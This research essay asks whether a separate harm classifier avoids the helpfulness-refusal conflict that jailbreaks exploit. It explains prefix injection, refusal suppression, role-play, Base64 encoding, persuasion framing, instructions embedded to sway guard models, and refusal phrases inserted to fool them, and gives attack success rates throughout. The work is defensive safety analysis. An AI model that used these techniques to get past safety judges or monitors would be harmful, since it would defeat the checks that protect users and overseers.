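# Does a separate harm classifier avoid the conflict between helpfulness and refusal?

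## Competing objectives in safety-trained models, and what a harm judge is

Companies that offer chatbots train them to refuse some requests, such as those for help with fraud or instructions for building weapons. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets such a model to answer a request it was trained to refuse. Users began sharing jailbreaks soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and developers have trained against them ever since without eliminating them. Many developers therefore add a separate component that reads the model's input or output and labels it harmful or harmless. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper on monitoring Google's Gemini models, describes such components as standard for frontier models because training alone does not yet prevent all misuse.

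Adding a harm classifier to a chatbot is useful in itself as a second safeguard, but it may have a further advantage. A chatbot has to help people and also refuse them, and many jailbreaks exploit the conflict between these demands. A classifier only labels text, so it seems to have no such conflict for an attacker to exploit. Whether that holds depends on what exactly conflicts inside the chatbot, which in turn depends on how developers build it.

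### How one model comes to have several aims

The language model that answers the user (the generator, from here on) is a single large network whose weights developers adjust in stages. During pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, across an enormous body of text. It can then continue almost any document, but it has no settled habit of answering questions or declining them. Developers next train it to follow instructions, using example responses and ratings of its outputs. Safety training teaches it to refuse harmful requests, again with feedback from human raters or another model. In practice, instruction training and safety training overlap a good deal.

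Later stages do not wipe out earlier ones, and developers would not want them to, since the knowledge and fluency come from pretraining. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, point to the training objective of InstructGPT, the OpenAI model on which GPT-4 built. Roughly, training maximises

reward − β × (divergence from the earlier model) + γ × (likelihood of pretraining text)

where β and γ are positive constants. The reward reflects what raters like, which includes both useful answers and proper refusals. The middle term penalises the model for drifting away from how it wrote before this stage, and the last one pays it for remaining a good predictor of ordinary text. Training looks for weights that do well on the whole sum. Nothing in the sum gives refusal priority when the terms disagree, so even during safety training the process trades refusal against everything else.

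### Two ways for safety training to fail

Wei and colleagues hypothesise that one reason jailbreaks work is a failure they call competing objectives, in which the prompt forces the model to choose between refusing and doing something that the rest of its training strongly favours.

Prefix injection is the clearest case. The user asks the generator to begin its reply with a cheerful, agreeable phrase and then answer a harmful question. The generator writes the phrase because that request is harmless in itself, and training penalises models for refusing harmless instructions. Each new token is conditioned on all the text before it, so the generator must now continue a reply that begins with enthusiastic agreement. In the pretraining data, texts that begin that way rarely turn into refusals.

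In refusal suppression, the user gives style rules that exclude the normal wording of a refusal, by banning apologies, disclaimers and a list of words common in refusals. Following these rules makes the usual first tokens of a refusal less likely, so the model opens with something else. Once an answer is under way, the pretraining objective favours continuing it over abruptly reversing.

Role-play uses both methods. A long set of instructions describes a character without scruples and tells the generator to begin each reply with that character's label. The instruction-following objective favours staying in character, and the label works much like an injected prefix. Role-play is also the best-known kind of framing, which means putting text around a request (a role, a story, a stated purpose) without changing the information sought.

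The other failure, mismatched generalization, does not require conflicting objectives. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a generator can understand requests in forms that its safety training never included. Wei and colleagues' main example is Base64, a standard way of writing data as a string of letters and digits. GPT-4 had learned enough Base64 to follow instructions written in it, but presumably had not been trained to refuse them in that form. For harm judges, this failure looks more worrying than competing objectives. A judge has no helpful answer to give, but it can certainly receive inputs that its training did not cover or that it cannot read.

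### What the 2023 experiments found

Wei and colleagues ran their tests in April and May 2023 on GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude v1.3 and the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo. Developers replaced all three models long ago, so the success rates are out of date. The design of the tests is still worth knowing because the evidence for the conflict account comes from it.

They tried 30 attack methods on 32 curated prompts. Half of the prompts came from OpenAI's report on GPT-4 and half from Anthropic's red-teaming data (deliberate attacks on a system to find its weaknesses), so the developers had already used such requests in their safety work. They then tested the three strongest attacks on 317 held-out prompts that neither GPT-4 nor Claude would answer when asked plainly. The researchers did not look at these prompts until they had collected the data. They labelled every output by hand as a refusal, an on-topic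 harmful answer, or unclear. They did not check whether the harmful answers were correct, so the figures show how often the attacks overcame refusals, but not how often the answers could have helped someone cause harm.

Without an attack, GPT-4 answered one of the 32 curated prompts and Claude answered none. Most of the simple attacks worked on a minority of prompts, but a combination of prefix injection, refusal suppression, Base64, style rules and a website format worked on 94% of the curated prompts with GPT-4 and 81% with Claude, and on 93% and 87% of the held-out prompts, respectively. For each of the 32 curated prompts, at least one attack worked on GPT-4 and at least one worked on Claude.

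These rates show that the models were vulnerable but do little to explain why. To investigate the cause, Wei and colleagues ran ablations, which change one ingredient of an attack and keep the rest the same. For prefix injection, they replaced the agreeable opening phrase with a neutral greeting. For refusal suppression, they inverted the rules so that the prompt encouraged apologies and disclaimers. The table gives their reported share of the 32 curated prompts that drew a harmful answer.

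| Version of the prompt | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain request | 3% | 0% | 3% |
| Prefix injection | 22% | 0% | 28% |
| Same, with a neutral prefix | 6% | 0% | 3% |
| Refusal suppression | 25% | 16% | 28% |
| Same, with the rules inverted | 0% | 0% | 0% |

On the two OpenAI models, the results match what the conflict account predicts. Telling the model how to begin its answer has almost no effect unless the opening words make refusal an unnatural continuation. However, the 22% is only seven of 32 prompts, compared with two for the neutral greeting, and prefix injection had no effect on Claude. The inverted rules are not fully neutral as a control because they encourage the model to refuse, though this could have had little effect when the rate for plain requests was only 3%. The ablations show that wording matters in the expected direction, but they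 cannot show that two objectives conflict inside the network. Wei and colleagues, who had no access to the weights, describe their confirmation as indirect.

One popular role-play attack worked on GPT-4 for 75% of the curated prompts and 86% of the held-out ones, but on Claude for none of either. Wei and colleagues cite evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse harmful role-play, and they write that every role-play attack on it failed, although their results show that a variant combining role-play with an injected rant succeeded on three of the 32 prompts. Claude's resistance was narrow, because the combined attacks succeeded on it about as often as on GPT-4. Under two of the four role-play attacks, Claude also failed to answer a harmless question whose answer was "unicorn". Calling this pattern matching would be too strong, but the training seems to have taught Claude to refuse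 a recognisable style of prompt rather than to assess the request within it.

The same popular role-play prompt worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo 97% of the time, while Base64 prompts mostly produced nonsense because the model could not follow instructions in Base64. So as OpenAI's models improved, role-play became somewhat less effective and encoding somewhat more effective, which is a reason to treat the two failure modes separately.

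### Framing still moves generators

Several studies from 2026 suggest that plain framing still works, even though models have changed a great deal since 2023. However, the best-controlled of these studies use small models.

Buskila (2026), in *Trivial Prompt Reframing Bypasses Safety Guardrails in Google's MedGemma-4B*, tested an open-weight medical model whose documentation lists things it should not do, such as naming exact doses or giving definitive diagnoses. He wrote 250 questions that all called for a refusal and put each one to the model in six versions, three times over. Asked plainly, the model complied 29.0% of the time. Presenting the question as an item from a medical exam raised that to 53.1%, and claiming that a doctor had already endorsed the unsafe course raised it to 43.7%. Two crude commands to answer regardless came out at 32.7% and 32.1%, and neither difference was significant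 in paired tests. (A regression over all the responses did find small effects for both, so they probably did a little.)

The effects varied widely by topic, which the averages don't show. Exam framing raised compliance on dosage questions from 17% to 71%, but barely changed how often the model said that someone could skip emergency care. The supposed doctor's opinion raised that rate from 2% to 25%, but lowered compliance on drug interactions, perhaps because asking the model whether it agrees invites it to disagree.

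The absolute figures need some caution. Compliance here means breaking the documented rules, which is not always harmful. For example, a correct warning against combining two drugs counts as compliance. The three automatic graders that Buskila used also gave the same label to only 36.1% of the responses. The exam effect appears under all three graders, but the doctor effect does not, because compliance was lower for the doctor framing than for the plain question under a grader that matched text patterns.

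I am more interested in which framings worked than in the size of these effects. A bare command to answer is the purest appeal to instruction following, and it did very little. The framings that worked made the request look legitimate. They may have worked because helpfulness to a student outweighed caution, which would still be a conflict between objectives, or because they changed what the request appeared to be. If the second explanation is right, a harm judge would have no protection from these framings, because it has to decide what the request is.

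Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, tested which parts of a role-play prompt weaken refusal in four open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. Without role-play, the models refused between 41.0% and 99.4% of harmful requests, depending on the model and benchmark. With role-play, they refused between 0% and 10.4%, averaged over four templates. Role-play may not account for the whole drop, because in every model except Gemma the role-play version also omitted the standard system message (the developer's standing instructions). A separate experiment kept the system message fixed and added the parts of the template one at a time. Adding task rules to a fictional scenario raised harmful compliance by 53.7 percentage points, and adding the scenario to the task rules raised it by 38.4. Adding a persona to both raised it by only 12.4. The persona therefore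 mattered less than the task rules and the scenario, which fits the conflict account better than Buskila's result does.

*Unpredictable Safety* (2026) reports that five open-weight models complied more often when harmful actions were presented as engineering or optimisation problems. Its evidence is weaker because the framed and unframed prompts also differed in subject, and nobody has yet tested the effect of removing only the framing. In *LLM-Based Persuasion Enables Guardrail Override in Frontier LLMs*, Nogueira, Almeida and colleagues (2026) found that persuasion over several turns worked on frontier models for some topics but almost never for others.

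### What a harm judge is

A harm judge is any model or component whose only task in the system is to determine whether text is harmful. Researchers also use the terms guardrail, guard model, monitor and safety classifier, without much consistency.

One kind of harm judge is a trained classifier, a language model fine-tuned on labelled examples to output a harm label. It is usually much smaller than the generator. Meta's Llama Guard and the Allen Institute for AI's WildGuard are examples. A prompted judge is a general-purpose language model prompted to assess harm, with no further training. A probe is a small classifier that takes as input a model's internal activations, the numbers the network computes while processing a text, rather than the text itself.

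Probes are attractive mainly because they use activations the generator already computes and so need little extra computation. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) repeats an earlier estimate that a probe needs about a millionth of the computation of a separate language model. Even so, in preliminary experiments on WildGuard's test set, *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) found that probes outperformed both guard models and far larger prompted judges, though the prompted judges had not been trained on that kind of data and their prompt had been tuned only a little.

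Whether a harm judge avoids the conflict between helpfulness and refusal depends more on what it inherits than on its cost. A prompted judge is a chat model that keeps all its training to help and follow instructions, and only its current task has changed. A trained classifier typically starts from a language model's weights too, but fine-tuning gives it a different job. A probe has no instructions to follow, but it depends on the activations of a generator that does follow instructions.

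Judges also differ in when they act. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of guardrails, distinguish judges that act before the generator receives the request, while it processes the request, and after it has written an answer. A judge on the request receives the full framing, whereas a judge on the answer receives text that may carry little of it. Some systems use both.

Wang and colleagues define a successful jailbreak of a guarded system as one where the guardrail allows the exchange and the output is nonetheless harmful. The attacker therefore has to defeat both the generator and the judge, and how much protection the judge adds depends on whether the two fail on the same prompts. Suppose that one attempt in ten gets a harmful answer out of the generator, and that one in ten gets past the judge. If the failures are independent, one attempt in a hundred succeeds. If the same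 prompts defeat both, the judge adds no protection and one attempt in ten still succeeds.

### Two kinds of error

The false negative rate is the share of harmful items that a judge labels safe, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it labels harmful. If a service receives 10,000 requests, 100 of them harmful, a judge that misses 10 of the harmful ones has a false negative rate of 10%. If it also flags 99 of the 9,900 harmless ones, its false positive rate is only 1%, but more than half of its 189 flags are wrong.

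Many judges produce a score, and the operator picks the cut-off above which the system blocks. A lower cut-off catches more harm but also stops more innocent users, so a false negative rate means little without the false positive rate. One can score a generator the same way by counting its refusals as flags. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) did this on reworded prompts and found that the models typically failed to refuse about 68% of harmful requests (the false negative rate) and refused 4.5% of harmless ones (the false positive rate). A separate judge has to lower the first rate without raising the second much.

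An experiment on research misconduct shows why that proviso matters. Meguimtsop and Acuna (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests*, gave eight models requests such as covering up a flaw in a study, worded more or less openly. The models refused about a third of the most covertly worded requests, but when asked whether fulfilling them would be misconduct, they recognised 91%. This gap is weaker support for separating judgement from assistance than it appears, because some of it must come from a greater readiness to flag any request when judging. The models condemned around one in four harmless requests as judges but refused only 2% of them as assistants.

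In the same study, rewriting instructions as questions about whether the act was acceptable raised refusal from 52% to 88% on 32 prompts. Answering "no" to such a question is both safe and helpful, so the two aims no longer conflict. But the user is also no longer asking for the work itself, and the experiment does not separate the effects of these two changes.

A harm judge does something like that rewriting to every text. Is it then free of the conflict, meaning that nothing in its training rewards it for passing a harmful text? If so, is it harder to fool? The test is whether its false negative rate stays low, at a false positive rate users would accept, when a harmful request is presented as part of a role, an argument or a stated purpose, or comes with an embedded instruction, which is a command to the judge placed in the text it is judging.

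## What removing the helpfulness objective changes in theory

A trained classifier appears to avoid the conflict because its training never rewards it for answering anyone. The training objectives of the generator and the classifier both have exact solutions, and comparing them shows which ways a prompt can lead to a wrong decision exist only in the generator. The classifier can still go wrong in other ways, each of which implies a different pattern of errors.

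### The generator's odds of refusing

Many later methods keep only the reward and the drift penalty from the InstructGPT objective. For a prompt x and a reply y, training then maximises the average of

reward(x, y) − β × log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

over prompts and over the replies that the model writes. Here π(y | x) is the model's probability of giving reply y, and π₀(y | x) is the same probability for the reference model, the fixed earlier version. The average of the log ratio is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two models agree and grows as they separate. Developers include the penalty because, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, a model that maximises a learned reward alone may exploit the errors in that reward. The reference has often already learned from example responses, so it carries habits of following instructions as well as of continuing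 text.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, build on a known solution to this problem. For each prompt, the best possible model is

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(reward(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. To see why, call the right-hand side the target. Solving it for the reward and substituting the result into the objective leaves β log Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence between the model and the target. Training cannot change Z(x), and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the model equals the target.

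Now sort the replies into refusals and harmful answers, ignore everything else, and suppose for simplicity that all replies of one sort earn the same reward. Dividing the probability of refusing by the probability of complying cancels Z(x), and taking logarithms gives

log-odds of refusing = log [π₀(refuse | x) / π₀(comply | x)] + [reward(x, refuse) − reward(x, comply)] / β

Log-odds of zero mean an even chance of refusal, and positive values mean refusal is more likely than not. The first term is the reference model's log-odds of refusing. The second is the extra reward for refusing, multiplied by 1/β. Both terms depend on the prompt x, which the user writes.

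A framing can therefore lower either term. A request for an agreeable opening lowers the first by making refusals rarer in the reference model. A claim to be a student with an exam tomorrow may raise the reward for complying, and so lower the second term, if raters (or the reward model that imitates them) give higher scores for helping students.

In an invented case with β = 0.1, the reference model leans slightly towards complying with a plain harmful request, with log-odds of refusing of −1. Refusing earns 0.5 more reward than complying, which adds 0.5 / 0.1 = 5. The total is 4, so the model refuses 98% of the time. A framing then lowers the reference term to −4 and narrows the reward gap to 0.2, which adds only 2. The total falls to −2 and the refusal rate to 12%. Either change alone would have left the total at 1 and the refusal rate at 73%. Moderate changes to both terms can therefore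 make the model usually comply when neither change would do so alone, which fits the strength of combined attacks in the 2023 tests by Wei and colleagues.

Refusing still earned more reward than complying under the framing, but the gap was too small to outweigh the reference model's tendency to comply, so the generator complied. Developers could restore the old refusal rate on that prompt by widening the gap to 0.8, but the reward model would then have to distinguish the prompt from harmless ones that resemble it, or refusals of those would rise too.

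They could also lower β. As β approaches zero, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes, the solution concentrates on the highest-reward responses among those that the reference model supports. The reference term then no longer affects the choice among those responses, which removes the pressure to continue text. The pressure to be helpful remains, and its effect becomes all or nothing, because any framing that gives complying a slightly higher reward than refusing switches the model entirely from refusing to complying. A small β also lets the model move outside the region where the reward model is reliable.

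Newer training methods do not obviously escape this conflict. Direct preference optimization (Rafailov and colleagues) trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model, but aims at the same solution as training with one. In *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) criticise it for teaching refusal weakly, because its push towards refusal fades once refusals become slightly more likely relative to harmful answers. Their replacement trains the model to refuse even after the first words of a harmful answer, and they report that attacks that supply those words succeed much less often. Developers can therefore weaken part of the conflict inside the generator, but this method still trains one set of weights to minimise α times a safety loss plus (1 − α) times a loss on ordinary helpful answers.

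The derivation shows that the conflict would remain even if training were perfect, but not that it causes any particular jailbreak. Real training only approximates the optimum, and only on the prompts that developers happened to include.

### The judge's objective

A trained classifier outputs a probability q that a text is harmful. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is −log q for a text labeled "harmful" and −log(1 − q) for one labeled "harmless". On a harmful text, the loss is 0.11 if q = 0.9 and 2.30 if q = 0.1. The loss has no term for a reply, so it doesn't reward a useful one. Training on a harmful text only pushes q up, however polite or urgent the framing.

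This loss also has an exact solution, in which q(x) equals the share of texts x that carry the label "harmful" in the training data. Written as log-odds,

log-odds of a "harmful" verdict = log [P(harmful | x) / P(harmless | x)]

Removing the helpfulness objective removes both the reference model and the reward gap. Developers of judges still have two aims. *DARWIN* (2026), a paper on training guard models, describes these as rejecting as many harmful inputs and passing as many harmless ones as possible. However, these aims apply to different inputs, whereas the generator's aims can conflict on a single prompt.

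The argument for a separate classifier is strongest for attacks that depend on the form of the reply, such as asking the model to continue a paragraph or stay in character. A classifier that outputs a label doesn't write a reply for these attacks to shape. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) concludes that a classifier reading the prompt is immune to attacks that act on the start of the reply.

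The argument mostly fails for prompted judges. Their weights were trained on the generator's objective, so the generator's formula still applies, with the verdicts "harmful" and "harmless" replacing refusing and complying. This usually causes no problem, because raters reward accurate answers and the most helpful verdict is the correct one. But the text being judged is part of x, so anything in it that makes "harmless" a more natural or better rewarded reply can change the verdict.

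The loss for a trained classifier or a probe therefore contains no competing objectives in Wei and colleagues' sense. Framing can still change the verdict, because the solution q(x) depends on all of x, including the framing, and a real judge only approximates that solution, and does so only on familiar text.

### Instruction following left over from the base model

Fine-tuning adjusts a classifier's weights until it labels the training texts correctly, but this doesn't necessarily remove base model behaviors that those texts never elicit. If few training examples contain commands addressed to the classifier, a classifier that obeys such commands has nearly the same loss as one that ignores them, so training does little to discourage obeying them.

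*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) reports that two of the ten guard models tested, from NVIDIA and IBM, sometimes wrote harmful content instead of a verdict. The paper is a single-author preprint, and a prompt template poorly suited to a model might cause the same behavior. Even so, the models probably could not have written this content if fine-tuning had removed their ability to answer.

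In theory, developers can train a harm classifier fairly directly to ignore instructions in the text it classifies. They can add training examples that contain such instructions and label each by its actual content, so that obeying an instruction raises the loss. They can also replace the part of the network that generates text with one that outputs a single score. This prevents the classifier from answering the prompt, but an instruction can still influence the score. The equivalent training is harder for a generator, because its main purpose is to follow instructions in the prompt.

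### Framing that counts as evidence

Some framings carry real information about harm, and a well-trained judge should respond to them. Suppose that, among people who ask a certain question about drug doses, the odds that the request is harmful are 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. Some of them say that they are nurses. If 90% of honest users make that claim and 30% of malicious ones do, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by 30/90:

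4 × (0.30 / 0.90) = 1.33

The odds of harm are now 4 to 3, or a probability of 57%. A judge that lowers its score from 80% to 57% is correct, because the drop matches the strength of the claim as evidence in this traffic.

Attackers can then copy the claim, since anyone can type it. Once malicious users make it as often as honest ones, the multiplier is 1 and the probability should stay at 80%. If every malicious user makes it, the multiplier is 100/90, so the claim becomes slight evidence of harm and raises the probability to about 82%. A judge trained on the earlier traffic will still output 57%.

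When a harm classifier misses harmful content because its estimate of harm is outdated, the failure looks like a jailbreak from the outside, although the classifier has no competing objectives. Training on new examples can correct the estimate. The same training can correct an outdated estimate in the model that generates responses, but it doesn't remove that model's reward for being helpful.

How much framing can still influence the judge depends partly on what the label "harmful" means. If it means that the information would be dangerous in anyone's hands, as with instructions for a nerve agent, a stated profession is irrelevant by definition and the ideal judge ignores it. If the label depends on probable use, as it must for many medical and security questions, an accurate judge has to take framing into account.

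A classifier that judges answers can also learn to rely on unintended cues. Developers often use safety-trained models to build the training sets for these classifiers. If apologies appear mostly in the harmless answers, an apology lowers the estimated probability of harm in any answer that contains one. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) tested nine variants from six families of guard models and found that inserting refusal phrases into a harmful answer could change the verdict to harmless, even though the harmful content was still there. A guard trained on a different dataset was much less vulnerable, which suggests that the training data is the main cause.

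### Inputs unlike the training data

The solution for q(x) holds only where the judge has seen enough examples. Elsewhere the loss does not determine q, and the verdict depends on how the network generalizes from its training examples. This is the same problem of mismatched generalization, and removing the helpfulness objective does not fix it. Young's best guard model, for instance, scored 91.0% on prompts from public datasets and 33.8% on new prompts, many of them framed as business or research requests.

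It may even affect a classifier more than a chatbot. Chatbots are pretrained on a very wide variety of text, and some of their caution may carry over to new forms of request. A small classifier trained on a narrow set of short, blunt requests might learn little more than the vocabulary of those requests. But retraining the classifier takes little compute, and each retraining can concentrate on the latest failures without risking the quality of the chatbot's answers.

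### A judge less able than the generator

Wei and colleagues argue for safety-capability parity, the principle that safety mechanisms should be as sophisticated as the model they protect. In their example, a filter that cannot decode Base64 cannot recognise a harmful request written in it, while the generator behind the filter decodes the request and answers in Base64. They expect this gap to widen as generators learn subtler ways of encoding text, and doubt that even human labellers could always keep up.

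*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) proves that if a prompt filter has sufficiently less computing time than the model, it can't distinguish some prompts that produce harmful behaviour from ordinary ones. The proof relies on a cryptographic assumption about puzzles that take a fixed amount of time to open. Roughly, the attacker locks the request inside such a puzzle, which the model has time to open but the filter doesn't. The theorem concerns a model built to cooperate with the attack, so it is little evidence of how often commercial judges fail today. It does rule out any general guarantee for a prompt filter with far less computing time than the model.

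In practice, though, the judge probably does not need to be as capable as the generator. It has to understand a request but not answer it, and understanding is often easier. It can also flag text it cannot read, but this blocks some harmless users who send code or rare languages. A judge that reads the answer may receive plain text even when the request was encoded, unless the attacker also gets the generator to encode its reply. The danger arises when the generator can extract a meaning that the judge cannot, and cost pushes developers towards that arrangement because a judge that runs on every message has to be cheap.

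### Helpfulness comes back as a cost

Developers count a judge's false positives as a cost, and through that cost the interests of ordinary users return to the system.

Ball and Haupt (2026), in *Don't Walk the Line*, set out how to choose the cut-off. As the score rises, blocking becomes more valuable and passing less so, and the best cut-off is where the two are equally good. If the score is a probability of harm p, blocking is worthwhile when p times the cost of a miss exceeds (1 − p) times the cost of a false block, so the cut-off is

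cost of a false block / (cost of a false block + cost of a miss)

In the example of the nurses, suppose the operator of a clinical service considers a false block twice as bad as a miss. The cut-off is then 67%, so the service blocks the plain question, at 80%, but allows the same question with a claimed profession, at 57%. If another operator considers a miss nine times as bad as a false block, the cut-off is 10% and the service blocks both versions. The same framing can therefore succeed against one operator and fail against another that uses the same judge.

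A separate classifier still involves a trade-off between safety and helpfulness, but the operator sets the cut-off once for all traffic. A user's message can change the classifier's score but not the cut-off. In the generator's formula, the prompt affects both how harmful the request appears and how much compliance is worth, so a persuasive user can also change how the generator weighs safety against helpfulness in that conversation.

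The separation isn't complete, because developers also respond to false positives by changing the training data. A developer who gets complaints about blocked novelists will add harmless fiction to the training set, and the classifier will learn to give fiction lower scores. An attacker who writes fiction then benefits from those lower scores. This is the evidence problem again, caused here by the developer's concern for helpfulness.

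How much a separate classifier increases refusals of harmless prompts varies a good deal in practice. *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs* (2025) placed classifiers around a safety-trained Llama model and found some improvement against attacks, but OpenAI's moderation classifier markedly raised refusals on XSTest, a benchmark that checks for refusals of harmless prompts.

The conflict can also return through the generator's training, because a judge that is independent at first may not stay so if developers keep training the generator against it. Developers sometimes do this so that fewer of the generator's outputs are blocked. Ball and Haupt point out that it moves outputs to just below the cut-off, where the judge is least reliable and both kinds of error rise. They propose rewarding the generator for outputs far from the cut-off on either side, so that harmful ones are easy to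 block and harmless ones easy to pass. In their tests on four open models of up to 14 billion parameters, this made what the whole system let through less harmful, as graded by another language model.

### When two layers multiply

Framing can make the generator and the judge fail on the same prompts. The share of harmful requests that get past both is the generator's compliance rate multiplied by the judge's miss rate on the requests the generator complied with. Suppose that a framing gets the generator to comply with 60% of harmful requests, and that the judge misses 5% of harmful requests on a standard test set. If the judge also misses 5% of the requests the generator complied with, 3% get through. If the framing raises the judge's miss rate on those requests to 40%, 24% get through.

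Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact expression for two layers that read the same input and fail at rates p₁ and p₂:

joint failure = p₁p₂ + ρ × √[p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)]

where ρ is the correlation between the two layers' failures. The product rule is the special case ρ = 0. The error from assuming independence grows with the number of layers. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If their failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If they are perfectly correlated, the figure is still 10%.

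*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested fixed text-matching rules and several prompted language-model judges as checks on the actions of AI agents, such as deleting a database. Of 560 actions that should have been blocked, two of the judges each missed 10.5%. If their errors were independent, both would have missed the same action in 1.1% of cases, but they did so in 5.2%, a correlation of about 0.43. The rules missed 13.4%, and the rules and one of those judges both missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent. Adding the rules to that judge therefore caught more harmful actions than adding the second judge did, even though the rules were less accurate on their own.

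However, Yang's test did not include an attacker who adapted to the layers. The rules also missed 52.9% of the actions in a corpus they were not written for, which limits the value of their independence.

It is also unclear why the judges failed together. Some harmful items are hard to recognise, and any two judges would tend to miss those. Yang estimates that shared difficulty explains 31.8% to 61.8% of the coupling, depending on the method. Alotaibi and Ahmed had the same problem when they attacked seven safeguards separately on an older open model. The same harmful requests tended to get through different safeguards, but two runs of the attack with no safeguard agreed about as closely on which requests succeeded. Controlling for how easily each request succeeded against the model without safeguards removed 71% of the association among the safeguards other than the guard model.

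The theory gives some reason to expect that the generator's and classifier's failures will be less than fully correlated. Prompts that demand an agreeable opening or ban apologies act on the generator through objectives that a trained classifier lacks, so the classifier should not share the failures they cause. A plausible professional purpose could weaken both layers, since it makes the request look more innocent to both. An attacker who can test prompts against the complete system will also search for framings that pass both layers, and the average correlation on ordinary traffic does not limit what that search can find.

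Each extra layer also adds false positives, because a single mistaken flag blocks a harmless request. Two judges with false positive rates of 1% block between 1% and 2% of harmless requests, depending on how much their errors overlap. Alotaibi and Ahmed's full stack refused 83% of harmless test prompts, compared with the 60% estimated from measuring its parts separately. Part of the apparent benefit of layering can therefore come from refusing more requests of all kinds.

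### What each account predicts

The accounts lead to different predictions for four kinds of manipulation: embedded instructions, role-play, persuasion (including stated purposes) and padding (surrounding a request with harmless, unrelated text). The table gives the expected effect on the judge's false negative rate.

| Account | Embedded instructions | Role-play | Persuasion | Padding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
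| Removing helpfulness is enough | None | None | None | None |
| Inherited instruction following | Large rise | Some rise, from the role's rules | Small | Little or none |
| Framing as evidence | None, or a fall | Rise if fiction in the training data is mostly harmless | Rise, most for plausible claims | Rise if harmless text dominates the judge's estimate |
| Unfamiliar inputs | Rise or fall until training covers them | Same | Same | Same, most for unusual lengths |
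| Less able judge | Small | Rise for long or indirect scenarios | Small | Rise, shrinking with abler judges |

Commands embedded in the text being judged are the best way to test whether a judge is following instructions, a tendency inherited from its base model, or weighing evidence, because the two can shift its verdict in opposite directions. Honest users almost never write commands to a safety filter, so a judge that weighs evidence properly should find text containing one more suspicious. A judge that obeys the command has kept some of its base model's instruction following. This tendency should be strongest in prompted judges, weaker in trained classifiers, and weakest in classifiers whose training included such commands.

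Role-play is harder to interpret because it combines a fictional setting with rules to follow. Experiments that vary the two separately would help. If the rules cause most of the failures, as in the generators that Chowdhury and colleagues tested, the judge is probably still following instructions. If the fictional setting alone is enough to cause them, the judge has probably learned that fiction tends to be harmless.

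Comparing plausible and implausible claims of equal emotional force can help show why persuasion works on a classifier. A classifier that responds to evidence should shift its judgement when a user claims a relevant profession, but hardly at all for flattery or begging. One with a remaining tendency to help might yield to either. Retraining the classifier on new labelled examples is a second test. If it made errors because attackers copied honest claims, retraining should remove most of the errors without making it discount every claim to be a professional, provided that the content of requests still separates harmful ones from harmless ones.

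Padding should have the least effect on a judge model that processes every part of a text thoroughly, and the most on a small one with limited attention to long inputs. Testing judges of different sizes on the same padded texts would show whether the effect comes from limited ability or from unfamiliar length, but only if the judges were trained on the same data.

Changing how a harmful request is framed should leave a probe's classification unchanged only if the generator whose activations the probe reads still represents the request as harmful while complying with it.

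## Measurements inside models: recognising harm without refusing it

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can record its internal activations, so researchers can check whether the model still represents a request as harmful while it complies. Studies from 2025 and 2026 find that when role-play gets a model to comply, its representation of the request as harmful often remains largely intact. Persuasion and some ways of disguising a request weaken that representation.

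### How to read a concept from activations

A language model processes text through a few dozen layers. Each layer produces a hidden state for every token, which is a list of several thousand numbers that one can picture as a point in a space with that many dimensions. A token's hidden state depends only on that token and the ones before it.

To look for a concept such as harmfulness, researchers run the model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, and record the hidden states at one layer and one position in the text. They average each set and subtract:

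direction = mean state for harmful requests − mean state for harmless requests

They can then score any new request by its projection, meaning how far its state lies along that direction. Some use cosine similarity instead, which ignores the length of the state and runs from −1 (opposite directions) through 0 (a right angle) to 1 (the same direction).

A high score shows only a correlation. If the harmful requests in the sample are shorter or blunter than the harmless ones, the direction will partly measure length or bluntness. Steering is a stronger test, in which researchers add the direction to the hidden states while the model is running, or subtract it, and see whether the output changes as the concept would predict. If it does, the direction has some causal influence, although a large enough change can produce hidden states that no real text would produce.

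Earlier work had used this method to find a refusal direction. Removing it made models answer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Because the direction came from comparing harmful with harmless requests, many researchers thought it was also the model's representation of harm.

### Two signals at two positions

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, argue that the refusal direction differs from the harm direction. They studied Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B. Chat software places a fixed template around each message, so a few marker tokens follow the user's last word before the reply begins. The researchers compared the hidden state at the last token of the instruction with the state at the last token of the template. The model has processed the whole request by either point, so both states can reflect all of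 it.

The models refused less often when the closing markers were missing. On plain harmful requests, the refusal rate fell from 100.0% to 85.3% for Llama 2, from 96.0% to 58.9% for Llama 3 and from 98.0% to 81.3% for Qwen2. Part of the refusal therefore seems to form after the user's text has ended.

To find out what each position encodes, they looked at the model's mistakes. They computed one centre from harmful requests that the model refused and another from harmless requests that it accepted, and then scored other requests by

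cosine similarity to the harmful centre − cosine similarity to the harmless centre

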